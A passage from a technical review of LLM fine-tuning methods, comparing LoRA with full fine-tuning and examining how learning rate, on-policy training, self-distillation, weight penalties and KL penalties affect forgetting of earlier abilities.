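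LoRA has four settings to tune besides the rank: $\alpha$, a learning rate for each of the two matrices, and the size of the random starting values in $A$. Thinking Machines shows that only two combinations of them matter under Adam, whose step size doesn't depend on the overall scale of the gradients. If a developer doubles both the starting values of $A$ and its learning rate, every entry of $A$ is twice as large throughout training, and halving $\alpha$ cancels this exactly. Halving $\alpha$ also cancels a doubled learning rate for $B$, which starts at zero and so has no starting values to adjust.

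One remaining combination, the product of $\alpha$, the starting size of $A$ and the learning rate for $B$, sets how fast the model changes at the beginning. The other, the starting size of $A$ divided by its learning rate, sets how many steps it takes to change $A$ substantially. LoRA+, a variant with a higher learning rate for $B$, therefore has much the same effect as raising $\alpha$ and then lowering both learning rates to compensate. Both slow the change in $A$ relative to its starting size. The team couldn't improve on the usual defaults of $\alpha = 32$ and one learning rate for both matrices.

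### Batch size and the choice of layers

With a batch size of 32, LoRA's loss on 10,000 OpenThoughts3 examples was slightly higher than full fine-tuning's, and the gap shrank over time. With larger batches, the gap was larger and more persistent, and raising LoRA's rank didn't reduce it. Thinking Machines thinks this is probably because a product of two matrices is harder to optimise than a single matrix. Both methods did best with small batches, so a developer who tunes the batch size may see only a small gap.

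Lee and Lee (2026), in *Beware of the Batch Size*, dispute the general advice that smaller batches are better for LoRA. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on 100,000 maths examples and tuned the learning rate for each batch size. Accuracy on GSM8K did not keep rising as the batches got smaller, and batch size alone could change it by more than 10 points. Larger batches were workable with larger datasets, while rank and model size made little difference. Lee and Lee compared plain LoRA with two of its variants, so their results don't show how the gap with full fine-tuning depends on batch size.

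The choice of layers has a clearer effect. Hu and colleagues adapted only the attention matrices, and many later researchers did the same. The feedforward layers, which process each token separately, hold most of a model's weights. On Llama-3.1-8B, Thinking Machines found that attention-only LoRA at rank 256, with 0.25 billion trained parameters, did worse than feedforward-only LoRA at rank 128, with 0.24 billion, so a lack of parameters doesn't explain the gap. Adapting the attention matrices as well gave no improvement over adapting the feedforward layers alone. The pattern was the same in Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only 8 of the 128 feedforward blocks in a layer.

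A possible explanation concerns how training on one example affects another. After a small step on example $i$, the model's prediction for example $j$ changes roughly in proportion to the dot product of their gradients, $g_i \cdot g_j$. LoRA on every layer approximately preserves these dot products, so its early training should resemble full fine-tuning. Each dot product has one term per parameter, so the layers with the most parameters usually contribute most to it, and attention-only LoRA leaves those layers out.

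### The saving in compute

Thinking Machines estimates the saving by counting multiply-adds (one multiplication and one addition) for a single token passing through a weight matrix $W$ with $N$ rows and $N$ columns. Full fine-tuning requires three calculations:

- multiplying the input by $W$ in the forward pass, which takes $N^2$ multiply-adds;
- working out the gradient for the layer's input in the backward pass, so that earlier layers can learn, which takes another $N^2$;
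- working out the gradient for $W$ itself, which takes a third $N^2$.

LoRA still needs the first two, but not the third, because $W$ is frozen. It does need all three calculations for $A$ and $B$. Each of these has $NR$ entries at rank $R$, so together they add $6NR$. As a fraction of the cost of full fine-tuning, LoRA costs

$$\frac{2N^2 + 6NR}{3N^2} = \frac{2}{3} + \frac{2R}{N}$$

For a 4096 by 4096 matrix, LoRA uses 68% as much compute as full fine-tuning per pass over the data at rank 32, and 79% at rank 256. The saving disappears at about rank 683. These figures omit the work of comparing tokens with one another in the attention layers, which can be substantial for long texts. If LoRA needs more passes to learn the same amount, the total saving is smaller or negative.

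LoRA can also reduce the computing resources needed to run models after training. A server can hold one copy of the original model with many adapters and use several adapters in the same batch of requests.

### Independent tests and current practice

Two tests come from Baseten, a company that fine-tunes models for customers. *Practical LoRA Research* (2025) fine-tuned Qwen3-4B to write clinical notes on 1,000 to 30,000 examples, and another language model graded the notes on five pass-or-fail criteria. LoRA at rank 8 and above scored about as well as full fine-tuning at every dataset size, while ranks 1 and 4 fell behind at 30,000 examples. This result fits the capacity argument and, unlike the original study, is based on output quality. In runs with 25,000 examples, each doubling of the rank lowered the 4-billion-parameter model's final training loss by about 0.009 nats, so adapters seem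 to run short of capacity gradually.

The second test is much larger. In *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026) trained nine Qwen3 and Llama models, with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, on four customer datasets. Each run used 5,000 examples for one epoch, and LoRA had rank 64. Full fine-tuning had an equal or lower validation loss in all 72 matched comparisons, so on this evidence the methods are not strictly equivalent. But the differences were small, and LoRA achieved a median of 98% of full fine-tuning's improvement over the original model. At the paper's default settings, the average gap among the Qwen3 models narrowed from 0.008 nats at 0.6 billion parameters to 0.003 at 32 billion. A gap of 0.008 nats means the LoRA model typically gives the correct next token a probability about 0.8% lower, in relative terms.

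A higher rank probably wouldn't have closed the gap. In a separate sweep on Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, raising the rank from 8 to 64 lowered the loss by 0.006 to 0.010 nats, but raising it further to 128 lowered the loss by at most another 0.0008 nats.

The best learning rate for LoRA was about 33 times the rate for full fine-tuning, rather than 10 times. Run length may explain part of the difference, because 5,000 examples give only 78 steps at a batch size of 64, and Thinking Machines expected a higher ratio in short runs. The ratio is also imprecise because the learning rates tested were about a factor of three apart. Using a LoRA rate of $10^{-3}$ everywhere raised the loss by less than 0.01 nats compared with tuning each case separately. A rate of $3 \times 10^{-3}$ was much riskier. Of the 1,008 planned runs, 38 failed to improve on the original model, and all of them were LoRA runs at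 that rate.

O'Neill and colleagues also tried their default settings on Qwen3-235B-A22B, a mixture-of-experts model with 235 billion parameters, where LoRA and full fine-tuning finished 0.002 to 0.016 nats apart. This model is much larger than those in most fine-tuning studies, but they ran only one LoRA setting per dataset on it.

It is harder to say whether such small differences in loss matter to users. O'Neill and colleagues found that, among runs with the same model, dataset and method, lower validation loss went with better scores on the customers' own evaluations (rank correlations from -0.38 to -0.88). These correlations support choosing a learning rate by its loss, but they don't show that LoRA and full fine-tuning produce equally good models when their losses are equal. In an earlier article, Baseten warns that even small differences in final loss can lead to significant differences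 in task performance.

Loss is an even weaker guide to what a model retains. When O'Neill and colleagues switched optimisers from AdamW (a version of Adam) to Muon, the loss on the new task was only marginally lower and the judged quality was about the same, but the models followed general instructions better on all four datasets.

*Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (Alderete, Betageri and colleagues, 2026) provides some further support for equivalence in smaller classifiers. Full fine-tuning's lead of 2 to 3 points disappeared on one of the two models tested once the learning rates of both methods were tuned with the same search.

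Fine-tuning services and software have adopted much of the advice. Tinker's software includes a function that converts a full fine-tuning learning rate into one for LoRA, currently by multiplying it by ten for every model. Hugging Face, which maintains the widely used training library TRL, recommends adapters on all linear layers, an effective batch size below 32 and rank 256 for SFT, eight times Tinker's default rank. In its TRL guide to *LoRA Without Regret*, Hugging Face also reports reproducing the original results, but the experiment it describes used reinforcement learning on a 3-billion-parameter model, so it doesn't confirm the supervised fine-tuning findings.

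## The case that learning rate decides how much is forgotten

Thinking Machines and Baseten compared learning rates by the loss on the new task. Joshi and colleagues object to judging settings by the new task alone, because a model can learn it about equally well at several quite different learning rates, while the higher rates can do far more damage to the model's earlier abilities. A developer who picks the setting with the best new-task score may accept that damage to gain a point or two.

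They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on three new tasks: multiple-choice chemistry questions, requests that require choosing a software tool and its inputs, and multiple-choice questions from the US bar exam. For each task they tried seven learning rates, from $5 \times 10^{-6}$ to $10^{-4}$, with batch sizes of 16, 32 and 64. Every run lasted two epochs, and they averaged the results over three seeds. They left low-rank fine-tuning to future work.

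Tool use gives the clearest example. With a learning rate of $5 \times 10^{-5}$ and a batch size of 64, the model scored 67.35% on the new task, but its average on six tests of earlier ability fell from 64.97% to 54.26%. With a rate of $10^{-5}$ and a batch size of 16, it scored 66.32% on the new task and averaged 63.54% on the earlier tests. The tool-use test has only 97 questions, so the new-task scores differ by one question, and the two settings learned the task about equally well. The second setting's average on the earlier tests was 9.27 points higher, though more than half of that difference came from a single test of instruction following.

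In another experiment, Joshi and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. The model learned more and forgot less with a lower learning rate and smaller batches. At a learning rate of $5 \times 10^{-5}$ with batches of 128, it gained 9.3 points on MMLU and lost 33.0 on the other tests. At $10^{-5}$ with batches of 16, it gained 12.1 points on MMLU and lost nothing on the other tests.

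Both comparisons change the batch size along with the learning rate. Smaller batches give more training steps per epoch, which helps a model learn from small updates, and in the full sweep they didn't add to forgetting at low rates. But on the chemistry task, adding steps with a third epoch at a low rate helped only slightly and didn't match the gains from two epochs at higher rates.

### Support from smaller models, and an exception

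Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Doesn’t Always Hurt General Capabilities*, had already reported a similar pattern. They fine-tuned three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters to do medical calculations from patient notes. Raising the learning rate from $10^{-6}$ to $5 \times 10^{-6}$ improved average accuracy on the medical task from 53.4% to 55.8%. It also cut the average on tests of instruction following, maths and code from 69.2% to 38.1%. (They tried LoRA at the same two rates, which were too low for it to learn the task well.)

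The learning rate that did so much damage here is the lowest that Joshi and colleagues tested. Their chemistry run at six times that rate lost only 1.4 points. The two studies used different models, data and tests, so a developer can't assume that a learning rate that is safe in one is safe in the other.

Lin and colleagues also offer a theoretical explanation. Suppose fine-tuning improves the new task by a fixed amount $\Delta$, measured by how well the model predicts the text. Under their assumptions, the loss of general ability is at most

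$$k_1\Delta + k_2\Delta^2\lambda$$

where $\lambda$ is the size of each step in terms of the model's output probabilities, and $k_1$ and $k_2$ depend on the model and data. Smaller steps shrink the second term but not the first, so even tiny steps carry no guarantee of zero forgetting. This is also only an upper limit, and the actual loss could be well below it at any step size.

A second result is that the largest safe step is proportional to $1/\sqrt{s}$, where $s$ is the expected number of hard tokens per example. Hard tokens are those to which the model gives a low probability. This prediction fits an experiment on classifying shopping results. When the example answers contained only a label, with no written reasoning, a learning rate of $5 \times 10^{-6}$ gave about as good a trade-off as $10^{-6}$.

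Lin and colleagues therefore propose giving hard tokens less weight in the loss. Their method, TALR, multiplies the loss on a token with probability $p$ by $p^{1/\tau}$, subject to a minimum weight. At $\tau = 1$, a token with probability 0.01 counts for about a ninetieth as much as one with probability 0.9. At the higher learning rate, TALR raised the general score from 38.1% to 50.2% and lowered medical accuracy from 55.8% to 54.2%. Plain SFT at the lower rate had a general score of 69.2% and a medical accuracy of 53.4%, so on these averages reducing the learning rate helped retention much more than TALR.

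*Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) reports a case where the lower learning rate did worse. It trained Qwen3-14B-Base, a model without chat training, on worked reasoning. After one epoch at $5 \times 10^{-5}$, the model's instruction-following score had fallen from 64.2% to 54.3%. At $10^{-5}$ the score fell to 40.5%, and a second epoch raised it only to 41.6%. The model also learned less mathematics at the lower rate. One possible reason is that the lower-rate runs ended after disrupting the model's old way of answering but before it had properly learned the new one. Whatever the cause, developers need to measure retention at low rates too.

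### Choosing settings by gain and retention together

Joshi and colleagues choose settings by adding two numbers. Let $\Delta_L$ be the change in accuracy on the new task and $\Delta_R$ the change in average accuracy across nine categories of earlier ability, which is usually negative. They pick the setting with the highest

$$U = \Delta_L + \Delta_R$$

On chemistry, this rule selected a run that gained 34.6 points and lost 1.4. Choosing by the chemistry score alone would have gained another 2.2 points and lost another 7.1.

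Giving the two terms equal weight is a judgement that a developer who cares about safety might not share. On the bar exam, an average loss of 9.9 points was acceptable under the rule because the gain was 23.3. In that model, the score for refusing harmful prompts fell from 77.2% to 65.2%, and the maths score fell by 19 points. None of the nine categories tests for emergent misalignment. Joshi and colleagues also consider a stricter rule, which maximises the gain subject to a limit on the average loss. With a limit of 3 points, SFT gained only 7.3 points on the bar exam.

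Testing nine categories for all 21 combinations of learning rate and batch size is expensive, so they suggest two ways to reduce the work. One is to test only three categories: general knowledge, maths and refusal of harmful prompts. These three led to the same choices as all nine on every task, probably because most abilities declined together. The other is to search the settings in order:

1. Start with the smallest batch size and a learning rate in the middle of the range. If average earlier ability falls by more than 2 points, try lower rates; otherwise try higher ones. Keep halving the range until no rates remain.
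2. Take the tested setting with the highest $U$ and try the next larger batch size at the same learning rate. If $U$ improves, repeat the search at that batch size. If not, stop.

The search needed four settings per task instead of 21. It found the best setting for chemistry and tool use, but for the bar exam it found one that was 2.72 points worse in $U$ than the best. Joshi and colleagues based the search on patterns in their results and applied it to sweeps they had already run, so it still needs a test on new tasks.

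During training, Joshi and colleagues tracked the loss on the new task and several measures of how far the weights had moved from their original values. None of these measures differed noticeably between runs that forgot severely and runs that didn't. A developer who watches only these measures could therefore fail to notice that a model has lost much of its earlier ability.

### The claim that models should learn from their own outputs

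The main rival explanation is that SFT causes forgetting because it is off-policy, meaning it trains a model on answers the model did not generate. Reinforcement learning is usually on-policy. The model generates its own answers, and training makes those with high rewards more likely.

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, compared reinforcement learning with SFT on Qwen2.5-3B, using maths, chemistry and tool-use tasks. They trained dozens of models with different settings and drew a Pareto frontier for each approach, joining the runs that no other run beat on both learning and retention. Reinforcement learning improved performance on the new task with almost no forgetting, while SFT's gains came with substantial forgetting. Because they compared whole frontiers, the result can't be explained just by choosing SFT's settings by new-task score.

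Their explanation is that a task often has many correct answers, and on-policy training favours the ones the model already tends to give. Suppose a model answers "What is 2 + 2?" with "four" 60% of the time, "4" 20% of the time and something wrong 20% of the time. A simple on-policy method discards the wrong answers and trains on the rest, which moves the model towards answering "four" 75% of the time and "4" 25% of the time. The KL divergence of the new probabilities from the old ones is $\log(1/0.8)$, or 0.22, the smallest possible for a model that is always right. If the example answers all say "4", SFT pushes the model towards saying "4" every time, with a KL divergence of $\log(1/0.2)$, or 1.61. Both models would always be right, but SFT would have changed the outputs much more.

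To test whether this matters for forgetting, Shenfeld and colleagues trained a small image classifier on a task in which several labels counted as correct. They measured the KL divergence between the original and tuned outputs on the new task (in the opposite direction from the example above). This divergence accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting, compared with 34% to 58% for measures of weight change. In their language models, it accounted for 71%. KL divergence, which isn't among the statistics Joshi and colleagues list, might therefore provide the warning they looked for.

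Other results suggest a looser relationship between KL divergence and forgetting. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) also found that reinforcement learning forgot less than SFT, but the correlation between KL divergence and forgetting across its experiments was only 0.52. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) notes that SFT on Qwen2.5-3B learned faster than reinforcement learning and did more damage to the model's internal circuits, so part of the difference in damage may come from the speed of learning.

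Shenfeld and colleagues' classifier experiment shows that on-policy training isn't necessary to limit forgetting. The classifier forgot less when they trained it by SFT on the set of correct labels closest to its original outputs than when they used reinforcement learning. A low learning rate may reduce forgetting partly in the same way, by keeping the outputs close to the original ones.

A theoretical argument also suggests that correct examples alone can't prevent forgetting. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (Liang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) analyses a simple classifier that can express each answer in several styles. A model trained with SFT learns the teacher's preferred style as well as the answer, and that preference can carry over to inputs where it changes the answer. Reinforcement learning rewards every style equally, so a model with no initial preference never acquires one.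 Under the paper's conditions, SFT causes some forgetting at any learning rate, however small, but the proof covers only a limited amount of training and a model far simpler than a transformer.

### Self-distillation against well-tuned SFT

Reinforcement learning needs a reward, which developers often lack when they have only example answers. In 2026, Shenfeld and co-authors proposed self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT), which avoids the need for a reward by using two copies of the model. One copy, the student, receives only the question and writes its own answer. The other, the teacher, also receives the example answer. At each token of the student's answer, training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. The teacher's weights are a running average of the student's.

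Joshi and colleagues tuned SFT and SDFT by the same rule, but tried twice as many settings for SDFT. The table shows the selected Qwen2.5-7B models, with changes in percentage points.

| New task | Method | Gain | Average loss of earlier ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | SFT | 34.6 | 1.4 |
| Chemistry | SDFT | 37.0 | 3.2 |
| Tool use | SFT | 28.5 | 2.8 |
| Tool use | SDFT | 28.5 | 2.1 |
| Bar exam | SFT | 23.3 | 9.9 |
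| Bar exam | SDFT | 26.7 | 5.4 |

SFT is competitive on chemistry and tool use. This is strong evidence that much of the forgetting reported for SFT comes from the settings used. Joshi and colleagues also had difficulty reproducing the amount of SFT forgetting in the original SDFT paper, even when they chose settings only for new-task gain.

On the bar exam, SDFT learned more and forgot about half as much. With a limit of 3 points on the average loss, it gained 18.5 points, against 7.3 for SFT. The advantage persisted in Qwen2.5-14B, where SDFT gained 24.6 points and lost 3.0, while SFT gained 19.9 and lost 5.3. Lowering the learning rate doesn't solve the problem when the model needs large steps to learn the task. (Replay may make such steps safer.)

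The comparison with reinforcement learning is similarly mixed. When Joshi and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on MMLU, well-tuned SFT matched reinforcement learning on both gain and retention. On the smaller Llama-3.2-1B, reinforcement learning gained 8.7 points and lost 0.1, while SFT gained 6.2 and lost 2.7.

SDFT also tolerates a wider range of learning rates than SFT, which helps a developer who can't run a sweep. Its settings still need some care, because choosing them by bar-exam score alone increased its average loss from 5.4 to 8.5 points and added only 0.1 to the bar-exam gain. Joshi and colleagues estimate that training with SDFT takes 1.9 times as much compute as SFT, because the student has to write out its answers.

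### Why small steps preserve earlier features

These sweeps show that the learning rate matters, but not why. A model trained at a low rate might forget less simply because it has learned less. Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, controlled for this by comparing models at the same training loss. They fine-tuned four 1-billion-parameter models on Anthropic's dialogue data. At any given loss, the models trained at higher rates did worse on six tests of general ability.

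They also compared the main directions of each model's internal activations before and after fine-tuning. At equal training loss, higher learning rates had rotated these directions further. For individual steps, the rotation grew roughly in proportion to step size, while further increases in step size gave smaller and smaller additional reductions in loss. Reaching a given loss in a few large steps therefore disturbs the model's features more than reaching it in many small ones.

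A function of one variable shows why. Take the loss $f(w) = \frac{1}{2}hw^2$, where $h$ is the curvature, meaning how quickly the slope changes. The gradient is $hw$, so a step with learning rate $\eta$ gives

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta h w_t = (1 - \eta h)\,w_t$$

Suppose $h = 10$ and $w$ starts at 1. A learning rate of 0.05 moves $w$ to 0.5, and a rate of 0.15 moves it to −0.5. The loss is the same at both points, but the larger rate moves $w$ three times as far because it overshoots the minimum at zero.

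At a learning rate of 0.25, each step multiplies $w$ by −1.5, so $w$ goes to −1.5, then 2.25, then −3.375, and the loss grows without limit. The steps converge only if $1 - \eta h$ lies between −1 and 1, which requires $\eta < 2/h$. At exactly $2/h$, $w$ alternates between 1 and −1 forever.

The curvature of a network's loss varies by direction, and its *sharpness* is the largest curvature, given by the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian (the matrix of second derivatives). Where sharpness is high, a step that would be harmless elsewhere can overshoot badly. In a real network, the overshoot can move the model to a flatter region, where the loss may stop growing but the model may also lose features it learned in pretraining.

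Much of the rotation happened in the first steps of fine-tuning, and Joshi and colleagues likewise saw severe forgetting begin early. *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (2026) derives an upper bound on the forgetting in each step, which depends on the learning rate times the square root of the current loss. It therefore proposes keeping the rate low while the loss is high and raising it as the loss falls.

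### Why longer pretraining can make a model more fragile

In 2025, Springer and colleagues reported that models pretrained for longer could forget more during fine-tuning, sometimes enough to end up worse than models with less pretraining. They called this catastrophic overtraining. Rofin and colleagues trace it to the learning rate used in pretraining. Under ordinary gradient descent at a constant rate $\eta$, a network's sharpness tends to rise to about $2/\eta$ and then hover there. Developers usually lower the learning rate towards the end of pretraining, which raises this ceiling and lets the model become sharper. A fine-tuning rate that suited an earlier checkpoint may then be too high for the final one.

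Calculating sharpness directly takes too much compute for a large model, so Rofin and colleagues added small random changes to the weights and measured how much the outputs changed. By this measure, sharpness rose over pretraining in all five models they examined. In SmolLM3-3B, which was trained for a long period at a constant learning rate, sharpness stayed flat until the rate began to fall, then rose rapidly. Forgetting after fine-tuning at a high rate increased at the same point.

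The timing suggests that lowering the learning rate during pretraining is the cause, but a more direct test didn't confirm it. Rofin and colleagues resumed pretraining SmolLM3-3B for 2,000 steps, once with a constant learning rate and once with a falling one, and sharpness was similar in both runs. They suspect that the run was too short or that the change of training data interfered. They worked mostly with models of 1 to 3 billion parameters and compared them by training loss, so their results don't show which learning rate gives the best performance on new examples.

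If they are right, the safe learning rate depends on how a model was pretrained as well as on its size and the new task. *Self-Preservation in Language Models* (2026) also found that sensitivity to the learning rate varied with the model and the new task. Some of its runs at high learning rates damaged earlier abilities without improving performance on the new task.

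## The case for penalising change in outputs or weights

Supporters of penalties argue that neither a low learning rate nor a low rank specifies what the developer wants the model to keep. A low learning rate limits every change, including harmless ones. A low rank limits how many directions an update can use, but nothing in the training loss favours directions that preserve existing abilities, such as the model's French. For a model to retain an ability, the loss has to increase when the model loses it.

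Li, Grandvalet and Davoine (2018) wrote in *Explicit Inductive Bias for Transfer Learning with Convolutional Networks* that fine-tuning an image classifier involves no mechanism for retaining what the model learned before, apart from starting at the pretrained weights and stopping early. Riemer, Miehling and colleagues (2025) extend the argument to LoRA in *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning*. They report that training adapters less than 0.5% of the size of the original model could still badly damage its general abilities, even with small datasets and few steps. They conclude that LoRA is just as prone to overwriting knowledge as full fine-tuning, because the product $BA$ can alter every weight. That is too strong as a general claim, since Biderman and colleagues found that LoRA forgot much less than full fine-tuning on code, but LoRA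 still lost a good deal of ability in their experiments.

A penalty is an extra term in the loss that measures how much the model's weights or outputs have changed. It is multiplied by a coefficient that sets its strength. Training is ordinary SFT when the coefficient is zero, and the model hardly learns when it is very large.

### Penalties on the weights

The simplest penalty is the squared distance from the starting weights, which Li and colleagues call $L^2$-SP:

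$$\Omega(w) = \frac{\alpha}{2}\,\lVert w - w^0 \rVert_2^2$$

Here $w$ is the current weights, $w^0$ the pretrained weights, and $\alpha$ the strength of the penalty (unrelated to LoRA's $\alpha$). Weight decay has the same form with zero in place of $w^0$. In experiments on image recognition, every penalty that Li and colleagues anchored to the pretrained weights did better than weight decay. They were mainly interested in accuracy on the new task, so this result is better evidence about learning from small datasets than about retention.

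Squared distance charges the same price for moving any weight, whether or not the model's earlier abilities depend on it. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, introduced at DeepMind, charges more for the weights that matter most:

$$\mathcal{L}_{EWC}(w) = \mathcal{L}_{new}(w) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(w_i - w^0_i)^2$$

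$\mathcal{L}_{new}$ is the loss on the new task, $w^0_i$ is the value of weight $i$ after training on the old task, and $F_i$ is the estimated importance of that weight to the old task. Suppose $\lambda$, the strength of the penalty, is 1. Then moving a weight by 0.1 adds 0.5 to the loss if its importance is 100. A weight with an importance of 1 would have to move ten times as far to add the same amount.

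The importance $F_i$ is a diagonal entry of the Fisher information matrix. One estimates it by running the old model on examples of the old task, squaring the derivative of the log-probability of an output with respect to weight $i$, and averaging over the examples. A high value means that a small change in the weight alters the output probabilities a lot. Near a minimum of the old task's loss, $F_i$ also equals the curvature in the direction of that weight. Using only the diagonal reduces the computation, but it ignores cases where changes to two weights cancel or reinforce each other.

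Kirkpatrick and colleagues tested EWC on recognising handwritten digits, with the pixels shuffled in a different fixed order for each task. Plain training on a second task quickly damaged performance on the first. Penalising changes to every weight equally reduced the damage, but left the network unable to learn the second task properly. With EWC, it learned the second task and kept the first. A network trained on ten Atari games in turn learned to play several with EWC, but never more than one without it. Results on language models are less striking. In Pandey's experiment with BERT, forgetting was still 15.5% with EWC, though EWC had the highest final accuracy.

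EWC is awkward to use on a large language model. It needs data representing the old task, and most developers of open models don't publish their pretraining data. It also stores a starting value and an importance for every weight, which takes another 56 GB for a model with 7 billion parameters at four bytes per number.

### LaLoRA

*Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* introduces LaLoRA, which avoids most of the storage by applying the EWC penalty only to LoRA's two matrices, $A$ and $B$. It is named after the Laplace approximation, which approximates a probability distribution by a Gaussian and also underlies the EWC formula. LaLoRA estimates the importance of each entry of $A$ and $B$ before training starts, then penalises changes to the important entries from their starting values. In place of pretraining data, the researchers used one small batch from each of three public benchmarks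 (HellaSwag, WinoGrande and ARC-Challenge).

$B$ is still zero when LaLoRA estimates importance, and the gradient for $A$ contains $B$ as a factor, so every entry of $A$ gets an importance of zero. In effect, the penalty restricts only $B$. In the paper's figures, exactly 60% of the trained weights have zero importance, which matches $A$'s share of the trained weights in the model it used.

The main experiment trained Llama-3.2-3B on GSM8K for 15 epochs at rank 16. The table gives averages over three seeds, and the retention score is the average accuracy on the three benchmarks. The "equal" penalty treats all LoRA weights alike, as $L^2$-SP does. The researchers used validation runs to choose two strengths for each penalty, one that favoured learning and one that favoured retention.

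| Penalty on the LoRA weights | Retention score | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60.9% | 24.8% |
| LaLoRA, favouring learning | 63.5% | 25.3% |
| LaLoRA, favouring retention | 64.9% | 24.0% |
| Equal, favouring learning | 63.3% | 24.8% |
| Equal, favouring retention | 65.7% | 18.4% |

The stronger LaLoRA penalty retained 4.0 points more than plain LoRA and learned 0.8 points less. The weaker one retained 2.6 points more and learned 0.5 points more. The retention gains are much larger than the variation between seeds, but the differences in learning are within that variation, since GSM8K accuracy had a standard deviation of about 2 points in both LaLoRA settings. LaLoRA therefore appears to have learned about as much as plain LoRA.

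Weighting by importance helped most when the penalty was strong. One LaLoRA setting matched the equal penalty's best retention score of 65.7% and reached 24.9% on GSM8K, compared with 18.4% for the equal penalty. On the harder MATH problems, the advantage mostly disappeared: the equal penalty scored 7.6% with 65.7% retention, and LaLoRA scored 6.6% with 65.9%. On the larger Llama-3.1-8B, LaLoRA's best setting retained 9.0 points more than plain LoRA and gained 6.0 points on GSM8K, while the best equal penalty gained 2.7.

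The experiment favours LaLoRA because it used the same three benchmarks to estimate importance and to measure forgetting. Estimating importance from WinoGrande or ARC-Challenge alone still reduced forgetting on all three, which partly eases this concern. But all three are multiple-choice tests of common sense and science, so they don't show whether the penalty would protect coding ability or refusals. Joshi and colleagues' objection to badly chosen baselines also applies. The LaLoRA researchers chose the learning rate for plain LoRA by its GSM8K accuracy, and a lower rate or fewer epochs might have achieved some of the same retention without a penalty.

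### KL divergence

Weight penalties work indirectly, because what a developer usually wants to preserve is the model's behaviour. An alternative is to penalise changes in its output probabilities, which KL divergence measures. For two probability distributions $P$ and $Q$ over the same possible outputs $y$, the divergence from $P$ to $Q$ is

$$D_{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_y P(y)\,\log\frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}$$

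It is zero when the distributions are identical and positive otherwise. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

Suppose the original model refuses a harmful request with probability 0.9 and complies with probability 0.1, and after fine-tuning it does each with probability 0.5. From the original model to the tuned one, the divergence is

$$0.9\log\frac{0.9}{0.5} + 0.1\log\frac{0.1}{0.5} \approx 0.37 \text{ nats}$$

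From the tuned model to the original, it is

$$0.5\log\frac{0.5}{0.9} + 0.5\log\frac{0.5}{0.1} \approx 0.51 \text{ nats}$$

The results differ because the first distribution in each divergence sets the weights in the average. The divergence from original to tuned averages over what the original model would do, so the penalty is largest when the tuned model stops doing something the original often did. The divergence from tuned to original is largest when the tuned model starts doing something the original almost never did. If the tuned model never refused, the first divergence would be infinite, but the second would be only $\log(1/0.1)$, or 2.30 nats, because the original model complied 10% of the time.

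A developer who is mainly worried about losing old behaviour therefore has reason to penalise the divergence from the original model to the tuned model. The divergence in the opposite direction is the better penalty if the main worry is new behaviour. The choice matters less when the model has changed only slightly, because the two divergences are then nearly equal.

For a language model, one usually calculates the divergence over the possible next tokens at each position in a text and averages the results. The two kinds of penalty are also more closely related than they look. Riemer and colleagues point out that for a small change in the weights, $\Delta\theta$, the KL divergence is approximately a quadratic function of that change. With the usual factor of one half,

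$$D_{KL} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta\theta^\top F\,\Delta\theta$$

where $F$ is the full Fisher information matrix. EWC keeps only the diagonal of $F$, so its penalty is a cheap approximation to a KL penalty. The approximation gets worse as the weights move further, whereas a KL penalty always uses the model's current outputs.

### Choosing the text on which to measure it

In the refusal example, the penalty reflects the change only if it is calculated on harmful requests, and a chemistry dataset contains few of those. The model's refusal rate could fall from 90% to 50% while its chemistry answers stayed close to the original model's, and a KL penalty calculated on the chemistry data would not rise. *Fine-Tuning LLMs for Translation* (2026) similarly argues that penalties on the fine-tuning data limit how far the model moves on translation inputs but do not constrain its behaviour on other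 inputs.

A penalty on the fine-tuning data also works directly against learning, because the new answers are supposed to differ from the old ones. *Towards Continual Learning* (Chavan, Sareen and colleagues, 2026) added such a penalty to SFT, using the divergence from the tuned model to the original. A weak penalty failed to prevent forgetting, while a strong one suppressed learning and still didn't preserve the model's earlier abilities. However, *Dataset Construction for Training LLM to Learn Analog Circuit Knowledge* (2025) reports that a KL penalty improved on plain SFT by 2.71 percentage points for a model with 32 billion parameters, and by more for models with 7 billion.

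Shenfeld and colleagues found that KL divergence on the new task predicted forgetting well. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) tested this on two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. On one dataset, a larger divergence on the training data was associated with more forgetting in instruction following and maths. On another, BioASQ, it was often associated with less. Each correlation rests on only six data points, so neither result is firm. Even a reliable correlation wouldn't show that penalising the divergence protects the model, because a penalty could keep it low on the training data while the model's behaviour drifts on other inputs.

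Chavan and colleagues also provide the best evidence against the claim that retention needs its own term in the loss. Their method, Subspace Tuning, removes from each training step any component along the strongest 99% of a weight matrix's original singular directions. They trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters on science questions for five epochs. Plain SFT lost 30 to 40 points on tests of earlier ability. With Subspace Tuning, models of 8 billion parameters or more stayed within about 1% of the original and learned the new task at least as well. So a restriction on the weights can preserve a great deal, at least when a model's earlier abilities depend mostly on its strong directions. (Plain SFT lost far more here than in Joshi and colleagues' well-tuned runs, so a lower learning rate might have narrowed the gap.)

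### Self-generated replay

The more direct remedy is to measure the divergence on text that represents what the model learned earlier. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, do this with the loss

$$L_{total} = L_{downstream} + \lambda L_{replay}$$

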